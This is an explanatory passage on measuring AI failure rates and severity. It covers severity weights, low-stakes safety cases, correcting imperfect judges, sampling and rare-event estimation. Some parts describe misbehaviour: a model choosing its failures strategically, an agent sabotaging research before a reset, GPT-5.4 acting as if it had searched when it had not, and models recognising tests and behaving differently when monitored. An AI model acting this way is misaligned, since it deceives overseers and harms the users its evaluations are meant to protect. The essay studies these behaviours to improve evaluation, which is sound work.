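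Real models with equal error rates can also differ in how bad their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tested 21 open models on factual questions and scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6 percent of the time. In Wang's fit to their more serious errors, DeepSeek's became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity and Ministral's about 13 times rarer, so DeepSeek's errors were more often severe. But the fit is sensitive to the scale. When Wang merged the nine possible scores into five, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one.

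Developers can therefore reduce harm by making failures milder as well as rarer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that a newer kind of safety training did both. This training teaches the model to give whatever safe help it can, rather than choose between full compliance and refusal. When the resulting models failed, they tended to give less usable detail, so more of their failures fell into the lower bands of a four-band harm scale.

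### When an average is enough

An average failure rate is all a developer needs when the stakes are low. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a situation low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, and if the developer can notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before the damage adds up. Only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters in such a situation. A situation is high-stakes if a few bad decisions could cause a disaster.

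The formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that any single decision can cost. The second, k, is the delay, counted as the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from an earlier one. With a perfect training signal and continual retraining, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, is at most

constant × ρ × k × √T

The total grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision shrinks. With a hundred times as many decisions, the bound on the average is a tenth as large. The system may do badly for a while whenever its users start asking for something new, but it adapts, and low stakes keep the losses small in the meantime. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The proof also covers only convex training problems, a simple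 class that excludes neural networks, although Christiano expects them to behave similarly.

Suppose a fault in the invented example goes unnoticed for 1,000 replies. It could do at most 1,000 units of harm in everyday questions, but 1 million in medication questions. Retraining afterwards protects later customers but doesn't help somebody who has already taken an overdose. A pharmacy could lower the stakes of its advice line by having a pharmacist check each answer before the customer sees it. Christiano points out that even when stakes are low, things could still go very wrong through thousands of small changes if people don't understand what the system is doing.

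#### A safety case that accepts some errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the developers train the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a simulation of a human judge decides who wins. This is intended to produce a system that makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases. Training continues during use to keep the rate there.

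The developers then have to show that this rate is tolerable. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each remaining error, as if the agent were trying to do damage, and restrict what it can do. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. A separate process checks this output, and the developers reset the datacentre. They argue that sabotaging the research would take some number Z of bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many before the reset.

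Suppose that sabotage takes 10 bad actions, the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets, and errors are independent. If 0.1 percent of its actions are bad, the chance of 10 or more bad actions between resets is about one in ten million. If 1 percent are bad, the chance is slightly over half. In this example, 99 percent good would be far too low and 99.9 percent would be more than enough, but both conclusions depend on how many bad actions sabotage takes.

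Buhl and colleagues also give a version of the bound for a training signal that leaves a persistent error rate ε′:

constant × (ρk√T + ρε′T)

The first term still shrinks per decision, but the second adds up to ρε′ per decision, however long the system runs. A developer can make the second term small by reducing the error rate or by limiting the damage one error can do.

Both the sketch and Christiano's condition depend on somebody noticing the errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors are especially hard to notice in AI safety research. Researchers can't measure directly whether a system is safe, so they rely on indirect tests. Misjudging what those tests imply can produce systematic errors that nobody detects. A wrong conclusion about a future system's safety could then go uncorrected until the company acts on it, when the stakes would no longer be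 low.

#### When a model could choose where to fail

In a high-stakes setting, two parts of the safety case fail. A few errors can do unacceptable damage, and retraining may come too late to stop the error rate from drifting. Buhl and colleagues expect that the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

UK AISI's alignment team adds that a guaranteed success rate of 1 − ε doesn't determine which replies fail. A sufficiently advanced model could choose its failures strategically, whereas the standard theory treats them as random. In the table of 100 bad replies, random failures do 1,270 units of harm on average. A model that chose its failures to maximise harm would put all 100 in medication and do 100,000 units of harm while still being 99 percent good.

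As a partial remedy, the team suggests averaging over many of the model's outputs, so that no single response decides anything. Another, from Buhl and colleagues, is to apply the checks to proposed actions before the system carries them out. They also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes when an error would be severe, which would leave mainly minor errors in the trained system, but the sketch offers no measurements to support this.

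### Grading severity in real conversations

Severity is much harder to assign to real conversations than to invented slices. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to grade it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values.

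An AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs about reality, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for each grade.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
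|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The potential for distorted actions is the most common of the three problems at the mild and moderate grades and the rarest at the severe grade. So which problem is worst depends on how much more a severe case counts than a mild one. The next table shows harm scores per 1,000 conversations, calculated by multiplying these rates by three sets of weights.

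| Weights (mild:moderate:severe) | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 22 | 20 | 30 |
| 1:10:100 | 134 | 110 | 126 |
| 1:10:1,000 | 827 | 538 | 276 |

If every case counts equally, distorted actions are the biggest problem. With the last set of weights, distorted beliefs are three times as big a problem as distorted actions. The study doesn't specify which weights to use, so it supports either ranking.

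Sharma and colleagues put the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs at 0.076 percent of conversations, which leaves 99.924 percent without it. They calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that severe potential. As in the invented dataset, the risk was concentrated in a small part of use. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software development, which made up about 40 percent of the total.

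These grades describe potential harm, much of which may never occur. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Dividing these figures by the combined moderate and severe rates shows that about one in ten risky conversations about beliefs had such signs, but only about one in fifty about actions. A realistic estimate of expected harm would need to adjust severity for this difference. The true rates are probably higher, because somebody who sends a message drafted by Claude and regrets it may never come back to mention it.

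The grading is too rough for precise totals. On a test set, the AI grader was within one grade of a human's rating more than 95 percent of the time, but with weights of 1:10:1,000, mistaking a moderate case for a severe one multiplies its weight by 100. Users' ratings wouldn't be a good substitute, since people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential.

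### Objections to severity weights

The choice of severities largely determines the result, and there is no agreed way to make it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more careful methods, used in the medical benchmark NOHARM. The benchmark uses 100 real consultations between doctors and specialists, lightly altered to protect patients. For each case, three doctors rated the harm of taking, or failing to take, each of many possible actions. The overall score weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24.

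Wu and colleagues arrived at that 24-to-1 ratio by trying many sets of weights and choosing the lowest ones at which small changes left the ranking of AI systems almost the same. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it can't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, or that the weights reflect what patients would care about.

Other scales contain similar choices. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) weights text-recognition mistakes by severity on a five-level scale and treats the levels as equally spaced, so the worst kind of mistake counts only four times as much as one that a reader can easily repair. *MME-Safety* (2026) scores minor, reversible harm from 1 to 3 and lethal or catastrophic harm from 7 to 10. In an average of these scores, a death counts at most ten times as much as a minor harm.

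Judges also disagree about severity. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people scored a wrong colour about 20 points lower in severity than a wrong age, while GPT-4o scored the two almost the same. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a jury of AI models for rating medical answers, cites an earlier finding that agreement between AI judges' absolute scores was about 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge was consistent with itself, so using only one would hide the disagreement.

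#### One extreme value can swamp the total

In the invented dataset, correcting one medication reply removes 1,000 units of harm, while correcting all 54 of the other bad replies removes 738. A developer who looked only at the total would have almost no reason to improve anything but medication. As the severity of medication errors rises, the stakes-weighted share approaches 54 percent, the ordinary percentage for the medication slice.

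Rarer and larger harms make this worse. Suppose one reply in a million helps somebody cause a disaster with a severity of 1 billion. This adds 1,000 units to the expected harm per reply, over 200 times as much as all the other failures together. If the true severity were ten times lower, the total would be almost ten times lower too. The total would depend mostly on the disaster's probability and severity, which nobody has measured, and the thousands of carefully labelled replies would hardly affect it.

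#### Some harms may not be tradeable

Adding up harms also means treating enough small ones as equal to a large one. If a wrong trivia answer has a severity of 1 and a dangerous answer about medication has a severity of 1,000, a model that gives one fewer dangerous answer and 999 more wrong trivia answers counts as an improvement, which may be acceptable. But a model that gives one more dangerous answer and 1,001 fewer wrong trivia answers also counts as an improvement, and many people would reject that trade no matter how many trivia mistakes it prevented. Raising the severity of a dangerous answer to a million doesn't answer their objection, because enough trivia mistakes would still outweigh it.

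A total also doesn't show who is harmed. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has judges rate the likelihood of harm for a particular user separately from its severity. Advice to take on a large debt is much more dangerous for someone with no income. Two models could have the same expected harm even if one causes small losses to many users and the other ruins the few who were already in trouble.

### Ranges, bands and limits

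A developer can respond to disagreement over the weights by reporting the result for several of them. With the other severities unchanged, the invented dataset gives these figures:

| Severity of a medication error | Good by stakes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 55.1% |

If one model is better than another in every slice, it ranks higher whatever weights or shared mix the developer chooses. If each is better in a different slice, reporting results for a range of weights may show only that the ranking depends on the weights. The developer loses the single figure and perhaps a definite ranking, and still has to decide how wide the range should be. A range also doesn't settle whether enough small harms should outweigh a large one, since every set of weights in it allows them to.

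Reporting each severity band separately avoids that exchange rate. Sharma and colleagues do this, and Wu and colleagues report severe harm on its own as well as in their weighted score. Across 20 general AI models and 4 clinical tools, following the system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. A hospital can use that range without accepting the 1:8:24 ratio.

The boundaries between severity bands are as open to dispute as weights. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset for safety training, classes events that may kill individuals as moderate harm and reserves severe harm for events that affect whole groups. *MME-Safety* puts any lethal consequence in its highest band. NOHARM counts a harm as severe only if all three doctors rated it so, and otherwise moves it down a grade, so a looser rule would give higher rates of severe harm. Separate bands also can't rank two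 models when one has fewer severe failures and the other has fewer moderate ones. Somebody still has to choose between them, and may do so without stating the weights behind the choice.

An absolute limit rules out certain failures whatever the benefits elsewhere. *LLM Harms* (2025), a research review, suggests zero tolerance for high-severity failures in critical uses, even if that means not using language models there until somebody has shown they are safe. It suggests handling more common, moderate harms through monitoring and gradual improvement. An absolute limit addresses the objection to trading failures against benefits, and it prevents one guess about severity from outweighing everything else.

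But the developer can then no longer compare models that all break the limit, or models that all meet it. No finite test can show that a failure never happens, and even showing that it is very rare takes a large sample. So in practice, a limit of zero becomes a limit of some small probability that someone has to choose.

A strict limit can also cause harm by keeping a useful system out of use. Wu and colleagues calculated that a consultant who recommended nothing would create a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of their cases, more than any AI system they evaluated. Most of the systems' severe errors were also omissions. A model could meet a limit that covered only harmful recommendations by never recommending anything. Every system in the study would fail a limit that also covered omissions, and withdrawing the systems would help patients only if the alternative was better than the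 systems' advice.

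## How accurately can a figure such as 99 percent be measured?

The figure of 99 percent for the invented dataset is certain to be right only if the judge read all 10,000 conversations and marked every one correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and developers can usually check only a sample of a model's replies. When about 1 percent of replies are bad, either problem can make the measured figure wrong by more than 1 percentage point.

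### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the percentage of bad replies that it flags, and its specificity is the percentage of good replies that it passes. If a fraction p of the replies are bad, correct flags make up p × sensitivity of the total. The remaining 1 − p are good, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − specificity of them. So

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

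A judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity would divide the invented dataset like this:

| | Conversations | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Good | 9,900 | 198 | 9,702 |
| All | 10,000 | 288 | 9,712 |

The judge flags 2.9 percent of the conversations, and under a third of those are actually bad. It would flag 2 percent of a perfect dataset. A developer who replaced every bad reply with a good one would therefore raise the reported figure only from 97.1 to 98 percent good.

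The distortion varies between slices. If the judge is equally accurate everywhere, it flags 2.2 percent of everyday replies, eleven times the true rate of 0.2 percent. In the medication slice it flags about 42 percent, slightly below the true 46 percent, and nearly all of those flags are correct.

People can remove the false alarms by reading only the 288 flagged conversations instead of all 10,000. They would find 90 bad replies but miss the ten that the judge passed. AISI also faced this problem with an automated monitor for cheating, which it revised several times to reduce false alarms and then tested on cheating examples that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

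### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their standard correction, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives, solves the formula above for p:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented dataset this gives 0.0088 / 0.88, or exactly 1 percent. The correction fails if the judge flags good and bad replies equally often, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

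Near 1 percent, the correction can go badly wrong even with a good judge, because the developer has to know the specificity very precisely. With 2.88 percent flagged and a sensitivity of 90 percent, the estimate changes like this:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated percent bad |
|---|---|
| 97% | −0.1 |
| 97.5% | 0.4 |
| 98% | 1.0 |
| 98.5% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 2.1 |

Developers estimate specificity by comparing the judge's marks with human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. GPT-5.4 was right on 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, for a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. But with only three false alarms in 94 pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be from about 91 to 99 percent. The study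 included this uncertainty in its margins of error by repeating the correction 10,000 times with slightly different values. A developer trying to tell 1 percent from 2 percent would need many more labels.

Measuring a specificity of 98 percent to within half a point takes about 3,000 replies that people have labelled good. If people instead labelled 3,000 of the model's replies chosen at random, they could estimate a bad rate of 1 percent to within about 0.4 points without the AI judge. Calibrating the judge is worthwhile mainly if the developer can reuse the result for many models. Reusing it assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on each model, which may not be true if a new model's bad replies are more persuasive.

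A newer method, PPI++, starts from human labels on a sample and uses the judge to adjust for bad luck in the sample:

bad rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find 1.2 percent of a sample bad, and the judge flags 3.1 percent of the sample but 2.9 percent of all replies. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so with λ at 1 the estimate falls by the 0.2-point difference, to 1.0 percent. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. It works even with a biased judge, because the bias affects both of the judge's rates and largely cancels. However, it needs new human labels for every model.

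Whichever method a developer uses, the result should come with a margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to calculate one for the Rogan–Gladen correction, and how to choose which examples people should label to make the margin narrower.

### When human raters disagree

These corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people disagree too. Suppose that two doctors read the 10,000 conversations and each marks 100 as bad, but only 50 of these are the same. They agree on 9,900 conversations, or 99 percent, which sounds excellent. Yet if each had marked 100 at random, they would still have agreed on about 98 percent, because nearly everything is good. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

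kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors each mark 1 percent of replies as bad and agree on 99 percent of all replies, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. That is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The dataset is 99.5 percent good if a reply counts as bad only when both doctors mark it, and 98.5 percent good if one mark is enough. Sampling more replies would not reduce that gap. The doctors would need a more precise definition of a bad reply.

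The three experts in Ouyang and colleagues' fine-tuning study had an agreement score of 0.86, but at least a tenth of the examples in each of the study's mixtures were incorrect. We can't infer from that score how well raters would agree on the few borderline replies of a model that is usually good.

### How many replies to check

Suppose now that the judge is perfect but reads only a sample. If a fraction p of replies are bad and the sample has n independent replies, the chance of seeing no bad reply is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest bad rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5 percent:

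(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So pn is about 3, and

highest plausible bad rate ≈ 3/n

When a test finds no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the bad rate could still be. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is about 1 percent after 300 replies and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. The confidence level means that a model with a bad rate of 1 percent would get through 300 replies without a failure only about 5 percent of the time.

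If the test does find failures, the estimate is still rough. Three bad replies in 300 give an estimated failure rate of 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. With 100 bad replies in 10,000, the interval narrows to about 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

The replies have to be independent for the rule to hold. Asking 30 questions ten times each also gives 300 replies, but they give much less information about questions outside the test. If the judge misses 10 percent of bad replies, the limit after a clean test of 300 rises to about 1.1 percent. A judge with 98 percent specificity would wrongly flag about six of 300 good replies from a perfect model, so the developer would almost never see a clean result unless people rechecked the flags.

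### Stratified sampling

If a developer tests a model on 300 questions in the invented dataset's proportions, only about three will concern medication. A model that gives bad replies to 46 percent of medication questions would answer all three well about 16 percent of the time. With stratified sampling, the developer instead chooses how many questions to take from each slice, then reweights the results to match real use.

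The next table is for a hypothetical model that matches the invented dataset in every slice. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value.

| Questions (everyday/coding/medication) | Standard error, overall bad rate | Standard error, medication bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| 270/27/3 | 0.51 points | 29 points |
| 100/100/100 | 0.44 points | 5 points |
| 192/84/24 | 0.36 points | 10 points |

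The last row gives the most precise overall figure for 300 questions. In that row, the slices where replies vary most between good and bad get more questions than their share of use would give them. A developer who cares most about medication, where failures do the most harm, would be better served by equal numbers of questions from each slice.

Testing equal numbers of questions from each slice can leave uncertainty that the standard error doesn't show. A sample of only 100 everyday questions will probably produce no bad replies. By the rule of three, the bad rate in that slice could still be as high as 3 percent. Because the slice makes up 90 percent of use, this could add 2.7 points to the overall bad rate. Stratified sampling, like importance weighting, also requires knowing the slices in advance.

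### Failures too rare to observe

The most natural way to predict a model's failures is to test it on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI judge graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and later graded the new model's replies in real use.

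Over three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed.

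For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The same judge graded both sets of replies, so a close match doesn't show that either rate is correct.

Counting failures in a sample is not enough to estimate the rate of very rare ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

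#### Forecasting from near misses

A prompt that has produced only good replies may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures this chance for each prompt in a small test and uses the riskiest prompts to predict what a larger set would contain. Let Q(n) be the chance of a bad reply that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

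Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01 percent chance of producing a bad reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1 percent chance. If Q is this chance, −log Q (using natural logarithms) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and then 3.89, so one prompt in 100,000 should have at least a 2 percent chance of producing a bad reply.

The method fits this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues tried it on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not accurate enough to distinguish 99.9 percent good from 99.99 percent.

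The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest. The larger sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the tests. They contained the same kinds of prompt as the tests, but real users may change what they ask.

#### Making the failure more common

Importance sampling makes a rare failure common in testing, then corrects for this in the estimate. If a tester makes certain inputs 100,000 times as likely as normal, each failure on them counts as 1/100,000 of a failure.

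Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often very small language models, given random strings of tokens, would make a particular token their top prediction. The true probabilities, which they found by running about 4 billion samples, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for most of these events to occur even once in ordinary sampling.

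Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Extrapolating from patterns in the model's internal activity was less accurate, but still beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be practically impossible. They tested only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, while the failures people worry about usually involve long replies or many actions.

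In the same setting, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the best method depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The paper's new method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, an older method could do better because it tended to guess too high.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to full replies. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled replies from this unsafe version, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

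Their results also show that testing a single reply per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of the requests. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to others.

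Importance sampling of this kind needs access to the model's internals or its token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less extreme ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, and one in ten of those produces a very long reply, the chance of a very long reply is 1 in 100, and six such steps would reach 1 in a million. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to measure excessively long replies. Their prompts come from a mathematical construction, not from users, and they caution that the results don't estimate rates in real use.

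### When the model suspects a test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use, which is less certain if the model can recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

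A model could mention that it may be in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring an effect. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts scored high for awareness of being tested, meaning that the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a specific choice. But cheema argues that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether somebody is monitoring them.

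The error can be large. Suppose a model classifies 96 percent of test cases but only 5 percent of real conversations as likely tests, and gives bad replies to none of the cases it classifies this way and to 1 percent of the rest. Its bad rate would be 0.04 percent in the test and 0.95 percent in real use, about 24 times as high. If the classification made no difference to its replies, the two rates would be equal.

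A developer could look only at the cases where the model suspected nothing, but a test of 300 cases would contain about 12 of them. Even if all 12 replies were good, the true bad rate could still be as high as about 22 percent. Those cases might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being easier.

More realistic tests would help. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the records from each kind of traditional test, but 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones. Testers could measure the effect of suspicion directly by giving a model the same tasks with and without the cues that make it suspect a test, and comparing how often it behaves badly.
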